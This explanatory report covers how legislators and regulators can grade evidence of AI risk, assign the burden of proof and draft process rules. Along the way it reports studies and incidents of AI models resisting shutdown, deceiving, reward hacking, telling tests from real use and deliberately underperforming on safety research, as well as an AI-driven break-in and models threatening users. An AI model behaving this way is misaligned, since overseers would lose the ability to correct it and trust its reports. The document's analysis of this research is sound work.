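- What did you count, and out of what total? It helps to ask for one example from start to finish. Anybody who says that AI drove thousands of attacks should be able to pick one and show what the AI did.
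- Who outside your organisation has seen the evidence, and who chose them? If there is a good reason for secrecy, there should also be a date or an event that ends it.
- How often did it fail? A company that reports 181 successes should also give the number of attempts, what they cost and how many false alarms came with them.
- How well do older or cheaper models do with the same budget and the same help? Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the danger is new.
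- What do you gain if people believe you, and what do you lose if you turn out to be wrong? The answer can't show whether the claim is true, but it's a good guide to how much independent checking to insist on.
- What would change your mind, and by when? Amodei's forecast about the internet has a deadline of September 2027, which is better than most. But it only applies if someone builds more capable agents with the same faults, so a quiet year might prove nothing. A committee could ask Anthropic for a forecast it can test sooner, such as how much of a closed practice network its agents will be able to take over by a given month.
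- Would your proposal still make sense if the danger were a tenth as large? Letting independent evaluators into AI companies probably would, since it is fairly cheap and produces some of the missing evidence. Suspending competition law for a handful of the richest developers needs a much better case, because the public could pay for that even if the danger never appears.

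## How to grade evidence of AI risk

Most evidence about AI dangers falls somewhere between bare possibility and proof. A legislator who treats it all alike can only act on every warning or on none. Researchers have proposed finer ways to judge it. They can grade how well a test supports the claim based on it, or measure how much risk a model adds to what people could already do. A developer can also write out the whole argument that a model is safe, so that critics can challenge each step.

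### Does the test support the claim?

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The same result can support one claim well and another badly.

Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only 65% right. When a model scores well, some developers say that it has graduate-level scientific reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues check such claims for several kinds of validity, three of which matter most here:

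- *Construct validity* is whether the test measures the thing named in the claim. Nobody can measure "reasoning" directly, and a model may pick the right option by good test-taking instead.
- *Content validity* is whether the test covers all the important parts of that thing. GPQA has no medicine, no engineering and no open-ended questions.
- *External validity* is whether the result holds in other settings, such as logic puzzles or real scientific work.

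Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialised questions across science, and little evidence of general reasoning.

Claims about danger need the same check, as the gap between models' virology exam scores and the results of the Active Site trial showed.

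### Nineteen studies of loss of control

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of grading to loss of control, the most disputed danger. They chose 19 studies testing for eight properties that researchers consider necessary for an AI system to seek power and escape human control. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 study-property pairs to grade.

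Three of the authors independently scored each pair on construct, content and external validity. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. Fixed rules then turned the three scores into a grade:

- One "insufficient" score makes the evidence "speculative".
- Two or more "reasonable" scores, with no "insufficient", make the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study found evidence against it.
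- Anything else makes it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

In one of the 19 studies, Lynch and colleagues tested whether 16 models would resist being shut down. Models acted to preserve themselves, but a harmful act was the only way to keep pursuing their goal in the scenario, so they may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to survive. The study got "caution" on all three criteria, so it counts as weakly plausible evidence of self-preservation.

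Uuk and colleagues gave each property the best grade it received from any single study, unless other studies pointed the opposite way. They graded autonomous replication "speculative" overall because one study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it. The last two columns of the table show how the grades change if the scorers are stricter or more generous.

| Property | Studies | Grade | Stricter | More generous |
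|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs to reach a goal) | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Agency (planning and acting without help) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and running copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
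| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores it) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a wrong goal that fits the training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |

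Uuk and colleagues rated no property above "weakly plausible", and they described loss of control as a whole in the same words. They had no formula for combining the properties, because nobody knows whether all eight together would be enough to cause loss of control. External validity was the most consistent weakness, scoring "caution" for 24 of the 25 pairs and "insufficient" for the other.

"Weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the harm. A danger with a 1% chance of happening and one with a 60% chance could both get this grade if nobody had tested for them well. A legislator therefore can't multiply the grade by the size of the harm or read "weakly" as "unlikely". Uuk and colleagues think the grade justifies steady investment in better tests rather than dismissal or short-term alarm.

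### How far to trust these grades

All three scorers list the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, among their affiliations. That is a reason to check their work, which is easy to do because they published each person's scores. Their verdict is more modest than a campaigner might want. But they selected studies partly for how influential they were, and striking results attract more attention than null ones, so the collection probably leans towards positive findings.

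The scale is fairly coarse. Nearly four-fifths of the individual ratings were "caution", so the scale does little to separate better studies from worse ones. The scorers were unanimous 60% of the time, but they could see AI models' comments on the studies, which may have made them agree more often.

A more serious flaw is that two good scores can outweigh a doubtful one on external validity, which is often what policymakers care about most. A Google DeepMind study by Phuong and colleagues found that models failed tests of situational awareness. The study scored "reasonable" on construct and content validity and "caution" on external validity, so under the rules its evidence made situational awareness "highly implausible". Yet by 2026, Li and colleagues found that leading models were good at telling tests from real use, which is one part of situational awareness.

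The grades also predate the break-in at Hugging Face, because Uuk and colleagues assessed models available up to mid-2025. The break-in has external validity that no laboratory study can match, but one case can't show how often such break-ins happen.

For the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic test. To find out whether a model could copy itself across the internet, pay for its own computers and evade removal, they would have to let it try. Uuk and colleagues therefore ask regulators not to hold loss of control to the same standard of evidence as simpler risks. This is reasonable, but if the evidence can never be strong and weak evidence is always enough for concern, regulators can't use the grade to guide their decisions. Those who accept the lower standard should say in advance which results would make them less worried.

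### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what is already possible without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method around this idea for models whose weights anyone can download. Arvind Narayanan, Kapoor's co-author in the case against extinction probabilities, also took part. The method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, who would carry it out and how.
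2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk of misuse, though their findings were not necessarily wrong.

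The method gave very different results for two threats. One was fake sexual images of real people. People could already make these with photo-editing software, and a bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 of them depicting women. But open models could be tuned to depict a particular person, took little skill to use and could run on a phone. The images had real victims, and good defences were hard to find. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

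They judged the risk from open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same ones, and nobody had shown that attackers were succeeding with open models. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Anthropic preserved that advantage by giving Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first, but the advantage would shrink if anyone could download a comparable model.

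Focusing on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, turns a vague worst case into a question that researchers can answer. For example, the claim that a chatbot could help cause a pandemic becomes the question of how many more novices can make a virus with a chatbot than without one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm an open model will do later, because users can retrain it and remove its protections.

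The method works only if there is a baseline for comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk of an attack first without AI and then with it, but points out that loss of control has no such baseline. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of and doesn't weigh a model's risks against its benefits.

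### Can risk creep upward?

Critics worry about a regulator who compares each new model only with the models already available. Suppose the regulator allows any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk from existing ones. After 10 releases the risk could be 2.6 times its starting level, and after 20 it could be 6.7 times, even though every model passed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth and says the danger is greatest for open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw.

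This is a strong objection to a moving baseline, but a regulator can also measure each model's marginal risk against a fixed one, such as what people could do with no AI at all. Comparing a model with its predecessors shows how much good it would do to withhold that model. The fixed baseline shows how much danger AI has added in total, and therefore when society needs stronger defences, regardless of which model added the danger.

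Anthropic has added a claim that partly serves the second purpose. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it argued that the risk from automated research would be very low even if every AI developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company that makes this claim can't excuse a dangerous model by saying its competitors' models are just as dangerous.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power, aviation and railways already use them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, even without safeguards. This is known as an inability argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

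1. The main claim is that the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer breaks this into claims about particular attacks. One might be that the model can't help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a trainee security specialist could.
3. The developer replaces that claim with one about a test, such as that the model's score for finding and exploiting flaws in practice systems stays below a trainee's level.
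4. The test results are the evidence for this last claim.

Each step needs its own justification. The list of attacks must include the ones that matter, the practice systems must resemble real targets, and the testers must have drawn out the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to write down "defeaters", or reasons a step might fail. For example, testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does poorly. A hostile state may also have secret data on software flaws and use it to train the model further than the testers could.

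The format makes disagreements more precise, because a critic has to say which step is wrong. But an argument is less likely to hold the more claims it depends on. If a case depends on five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest adding probabilities in future work.

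An inability argument also holds only for a limited time. *Safety Cases*, a paper from the same year, includes in its standard inability argument the claim that a model will stay incapable even as it learns or as people modify it. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research makes that assumption harder to defend today. Nobody can use a general inability argument for a model that broke into AISI's hardest practice network in every attempt. Its developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will behave well, and both are harder to show than inability.

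### Who should challenge the case

Developers have an incentive to find their own safety cases convincing. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested what outsiders could add. The case came from the study by Phuong and colleagues that Uuk and colleagues graded. Its argument was that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals inside the company, because this would require both situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and tests suggested that the model lacked at least one.

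Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found that it never defined "severe harm" and didn't make clear which parts of Google would use the model. They also disputed the premise that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm. One of their examples is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, which involved no stealth. Their other example is weaker, because the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million from a bad software update in 2012, less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

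Barrett and colleagues judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. They had set out to show that the system was unsafe, a good way to counter the developer's bias, and they praised DeepMind for publishing enough to make this possible. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the model's release or had written it only as research.

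Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to safety cases that a company regularly publishes. In the first, a 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the February 2026 report, Anthropic also argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

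That second argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey's problems. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have seemed to support the company's conclusion. Five employees first gave higher answers. Anthropic went back to only those five and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

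METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not think the report had established it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of use in which no one had credibly reported the model automating a field of research. Outside review is valuable partly because reviewers can judge a company's conclusion separately from the reasoning behind it, since a company that reaches the right answer by a poor method may get the next one wrong.

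METR had access to unpublished material, but its agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to block the review. Anthropic didn't, and METR wants to limit this power to removing sensitive details. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Zvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August report, and thinks it should request one next time.

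A reviewer whom the developer can't choose or silence would be better. Reviewers also need time. Barrett and colleagues' work took about four person-months, far longer than the days or weeks in which companies often plan a release. Reviewers could assess the argument and the choice of tests while the model is still in training, so that only the results would need checking at the end.

### What a test report has to disclose

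None of these methods works if the developer publishes only a score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies that recommend ways to evaluate AI, found broad agreement that reporting is a weak point. To let outsiders grade a test, a report needs to include at least:

- the exact claim that the test is meant to support, and why the tasks are a fair measure of it;
- the version of the model, the tools and computing budget it had, and whether its safeguards were on;
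- how the testers tried to draw out its best performance, with records of individual runs for independent reviewers;
- the baseline for comparison;
- every result, including missing answers and answers that changed after a follow-up;
- any signs that the model recognised the test;
- the pass mark, when the developer set it, and what change to the model would make the result out of date;
- who ran and paid for the test, and who could stop them publishing.

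The third item would show whether a low score reflects a weak model or a test run with too little effort. The fifth would have revealed the problem with Anthropic's survey. AI agents will need further rules, because *Evaluation Cards* left out agent testing, where good practice is only beginning to emerge.

Some details have to stay secret, such as the steps in a test about biological weapons. Barrett and colleagues suggest that in these cases the developer should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers. Other readers would still know which part of the argument they had to take on trust.

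## Who has to prove what: evidence rules in law and policy

A regulator can grade the evidence about a model carefully and still not know whether the model is dangerous. The burden of proof then decides the outcome, because the side that bears it loses if it does not prove its case.

### How the burden decides a close case

Suppose a government agency estimates a 10% chance that a new model could help someone cause a disaster. If the agency must show that the model is more likely than not dangerous before blocking it, the model goes on sale. If the developer must instead show with 95% confidence that the model is safe before selling it, the model stays off the market. The two rules give opposite results from the same evidence whenever the probability of danger is between 5% and 50%, and reasonable estimates for a new frontier model can fall anywhere in that range.

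Existing laws put the burden of proof on the seller for some products and on the government for others. An American drug company has to show regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A company can sell a new toaster without permission, and a government that wants to stop its sale has to show what is wrong with it.

How much proof to ask for depends on which mistake is worse. Let *H* be the loss from releasing a dangerous model, *B* the loss from blocking a harmless one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. Blocking has the lower expected loss if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, roughly the standard civil courts use. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The formula assumes that the only options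 are full release and a complete block, but there are usually others.

A law can also split the burden of proof. Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade whoever decides. Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, so a law could make them hand it over and still require the government to persuade a court before restricting anything.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

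In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Around the same time, 17 academics argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. The venture capitalist Martin Casado opposed any new kind of regulation until researchers understand AI's marginal risk.

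Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting the bar for evidence too high makes the evidence harder to get. They think the existing evidence is biased towards whatever is easy to measure and whatever companies choose to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

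Casper and colleagues draw their most pointed argument from history. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by saying the science was unsettled. The paper prints three quotations without names and invites readers to guess who said what. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. The paper ends by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

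The similarity between the quotations is weak evidence about AI. The doctor's demand was unreasonable because the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier, on good evidence, that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI models cause pandemics. The tobacco case is a good reason not to let an industry keep demanding stronger proof as evidence accumulates, but it doesn't establish how much evidence a legislator should require at the start.

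The tobacco comparison is more useful as a warning about hidden evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recount how tobacco companies suppressed independent research and how energy companies documented climate risks internally. They add that AI companies may not have the same motives. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, sees another limit to the comparison in that some leading figures in AI, unlike tobacco executives, publicise the dangers of their own products.

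Hiscott also cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. Casper and colleagues make a narrower complaint about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta, and the article did not mention them. It later added a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. The complaint is fair, but these ties don't determine whether the article's argument is sound.

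### Rules that produce information

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban but not a labeling requirement, because labels provide some of the missing evidence.

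Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules. Governments could require developers to register frontier models, assess their risks, allow outside assessments, describe their security, document how they would shut a model off, and report serious incidents. In their February 2025 comparison, the EU had fully met nine of the goals, while the UK and the US had each met one, by setting up a government institute to study AI.

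One reason not to leave documentation to companies is that a written warning can be used against them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a flaw, an opposing lawyer may one day show that email to a jury. A company that investigates a danger thoroughly therefore creates evidence against itself, which gives an advantage to competitors that never look and so have nothing to hand over. A legal duty to investigate removes that advantage.

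Newsom commissioned the California report after his veto, and it accepts more kinds of evidence than Lofgren's letter did. Bommasani and colleagues include historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial tests as well as harms that have already happened. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. That prediction rests on physics, and AI researchers have no comparable theory, so the example supports using predictions as evidence but doesn't show that predictions about AI are reliable.

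Bommasani and colleagues mostly favour process rules: published safety practices, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm. They call this "trust but verify". Several of them also wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, so by mid-2025 the two sides of the dispute wanted many of the same laws. They still disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model, and the California report does not settle that.

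Legislators can get around the disagreement with an if-then rule, which requires a developer to adopt specified safeguards if its model shows a specified dangerous ability. People who doubt that the ability will ever appear can accept the rule because they expect it to place almost no burden on developers. Transformer recommended this approach in the debate over SB 1047 and suspected that anyone who calls for evidence but refuses to name a trigger may want no regulation at all. That suspicion seems reasonable. But testers have to be able to recognise when a model has reached the trigger, and Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4 showed how long this can remain uncertain.

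### The case for waiting

Early rules can protect large companies, which need protection least. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and half for a start-up that brings in $10 million. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as New York's new law does, and this answers much of the objection as long as the exemption stays in force.

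Early rules can also be wrong and hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues describe how design choices from the internet's first years persisted after their risks became clear, and conclude that governments should build in safety early. But the same history is also a reason for caution about writing laws early. For example, thresholds based on training computation are already a worse guide to a model's abilities than they were when governments adopted them.

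Casper and colleagues accept that computation is a poor proxy for danger, but they defend it as a trigger for process rules. If the threshold is wrong, a company fills in unnecessary forms, which they consider a practically negligible burden next to the risks of AI. That is surely right for a registration form, but not for every process rule, as American environmental agencies found out in the 1980s.

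### What evidence reaches American regulators

Before a US agency adopts a rule, it usually has to invite and consider public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted what each comment cited.

Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, mostly to websites, while a university comment of the same length had nearly ten. Civil society groups and government bodies also cited more than twice as much as businesses. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the business rate.

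Tran and colleagues looked for "information capture", in which an industry overwhelms regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. They found little sign of it in the comments, but more than half of the 779 commenters in that part of the study cited themselves at least once. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. About 42% of the cited research articles were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and all types of commenter cited them at similar rates.

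Tran and colleagues think the business figures conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because "business" covers every kind of company, not only AI developers, and the companies that cite little may not be the ones that demand evidence. A citation count also can't show whether a comment is right, and a developer's best evidence may be unpublished test results. The study does show that when an agency invites comments, businesses put less documented evidence into the public record than other organisations do. An agency that wants developers' test results will probably have to require them.

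### America's worst-case rule

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before going ahead. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw the act, issued a rule for cases where important information was missing. An agency had to obtain the information if it was essential and the cost was not exorbitant. If the agency couldn't get it but wanted to proceed, it had to write a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

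The Council gave an example in 1981. If an agency were planning a facility that draws in cooling water, and nobody knew how many young fish it would kill, the agency would have to consider the possibility of losing the whole fishery.

Masterman (1989), in *Worst Case Analysis*, traces how courts handled this. The federal Bureau of Land Management, which was spraying herbicides on forests in Oregon, argued that it needed to analyse a worst case only if the spraying would probably cause it. In 1983 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, disagreed. The Bureau then wrote an analysis, but in 1984 the court found it inadequate and also halted a similar programme at the Forest Service. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the herbicides, but nobody had established a safe dose, so the court told the agencies to assume that the herbicides cause cancer and only then to discuss how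 likely that was.

The Council first tried to fix the rule with a probability threshold, proposing in 1983 that agencies could skip extremely unlikely effects. Critics objected that this would drop the rare catastrophes that people most wanted to know about, and the Council withdrew the proposal. It then invited comments on a different approach and received 184, including 81 from business and industry.

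The final rule, in the Federal Register (1986), abolished the worst case analysis. The Council wrote that the requirement could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation", and it had also heard complaints that the analyses drew money away from more useful studies. An agency that couldn't get the missing information now had to do four things:

1. Say that the information is missing.
2. Explain why it matters.
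3. Summarise the credible scientific evidence that does exist, including responsible opposing views.
4. Evaluate the effects using theories or methods that scientists generally accept.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) still required agencies to consider catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided that the analysis had credible scientific support and was not "pure conjecture". The Council had replaced a test of how likely a harm is with a test of how good the evidence for it is. This seems an improvement, because people can often judge whether evidence is credible even when they have no idea how likely the harm is.

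The new rule had weaknesses too. The Council declined to define "credible scientific evidence" narrowly and, when someone asked it to delete the word "credible", responded with a dictionary definition, "capable of being believed". It also stopped requiring agencies to indicate how probable a harm was, although it encouraged them to do so when they had reliable figures. Without that information, a reader who is told that a catastrophe is scientifically credible may think it is likely.

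The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst case analyses until 1989, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) itself does not require them. The 1986 rule lasted much longer, but the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its NEPA regulations in 2025. By then, Congress had amended the act to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects.

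The worst-case rule governed only process, so an agency that had properly described the worst case was free to spray. The rule stopped the spraying anyway, because the task had no clear end and judges could always find the result incomplete. An AI law that required developers to describe everything that might go wrong would risk the same problem. Requiring a list of named tests would be more workable, because a developer can finish the list and a court can tell whether it has.

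### Pfizer and the antibiotics

European judges faced a harder question because the EU had imposed a ban. Farmers used to add antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. In December 1998 the EU withdrew permission for four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The EU feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant, and that the resistance would spread to people and make related medicines useless.

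*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that the evidence was incomplete when the EU banned the antibiotic virginiamycin. Denmark had already banned it but conceded there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors were not yet using that family of antibiotics. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said the data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a new study of live rats, which the committee said added nothing new. The EU went ahead with its ban anyway, and Pfizer sued.

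In 1999 a judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judge refused because the danger could not be "ruled out" and the consequences for public health would be very serious. If the final judgment had rested on the same grounds, it would have made worst-case reasoning part of EU law.

Pfizer lost its case in the Court of First Instance in September 2002, but the ruling limited when governments may take precautions. They may act without conclusive evidence of whether a risk is real or how serious it would be, but not on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They must first have independent experts assess the risk as thoroughly as the available science allows. They may depart from the experts' advice only if they give reasons of at least the same scientific standard.

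The court left it to politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable, because scientists can estimate a danger but are not elected to decide how much of it a society should accept. Judges would therefore overturn a precaution only for a manifest error. In practice, the government has a moderate burden because it must produce a serious assessment, while a company that wants to challenge the result has a heavy one.

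The court also applied the standard more loosely than its wording suggests. The EU had no proper opinion from its committee on the rat study, but the court excused this as exceptional. In a companion case about another of the four antibiotics, the EU had not consulted the committee on that product, and the court let it rely on opinions about the other antibiotics and on reports from other bodies. Segnana approves of the result, but a company could reasonably question how much protection the duty to consult gave it.

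The EU called its ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after more research. It later phased out all antibiotic growth promoters, effective 2006.

In May 2025, Anthropic had a small trial in which Claude Opus 4 greatly improved novices' plans for a biological weapon, a set of mixed test results, and no proof. Under the 1978 rule, an agency would have had to describe a possible pandemic. Under the 1986 rule, it would have had to discuss both the pandemic and the evidence for and against it. Under *Pfizer*, a government could probably have required the safeguards that Anthropic chose. None of this evidence would have met a standard of conclusive proof. An unsupported fear that the model will sabotage its users, but only in 2031, would fail under both the 1986 rule and *Pfizer*.

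### What current AI rules ask for

The main rules for frontier models divide the burden in different ways.

| Rule | Who must show what | To whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | The public and the state | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | The public and the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open |
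| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers have similar duties and must also undergo an independent audit every year | The public, the state and an auditor | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it explain, before release, why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable | The EU's AI Office | Published in July 2025; voluntary, but linked to binding law |
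| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers may give the government early access to models with advanced hacking ability | The National Security Agency and other agencies | Signed in June 2026; voluntary |
| White House accord | Six companies have an outside auditor check their safety controls | A committee of each company's board | Signed in September 2026; first deadline 31 December |

The three state laws are process rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation in New York at $1 million, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford. California protects whistleblowers and requires developers to follow the framework they publish, but the company largely decides what the framework contains. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A developer can therefore obey the law with a weak framework.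 Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

The EU comes closest to putting the burden of proof on the developer. A company that signs the safety chapter of the Code of Practice agrees to release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and to send its reasoning to the AI Office, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. A company that doesn't sign must still assess and reduce the same risks under the EU's AI Act, and show by other means that it has done so. From August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to fine developers and to have a model restricted or withdrawn.

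The US government has relied on voluntary cooperation. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval. A developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

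The accord of 29 September covers more dangers but gives the government less to do. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company will thus choose who examines it, and the accord does not require it to persuade anyone outside.

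The companies have at least agreed to a timetable. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. Stan (2026) reported the same timetable on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

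No American rule in the table requires a developer to convince an official that a model is safe before selling it. This fits the argument that policymakers should start with process rules when evidence is thin. It also means that American officials would have no clear power under these rules to stop a model's release if one of the new reports revealed something alarming.

### When a government may block a model

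Two recent proposals would create that power. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The government could block a model under this bill only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this part was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

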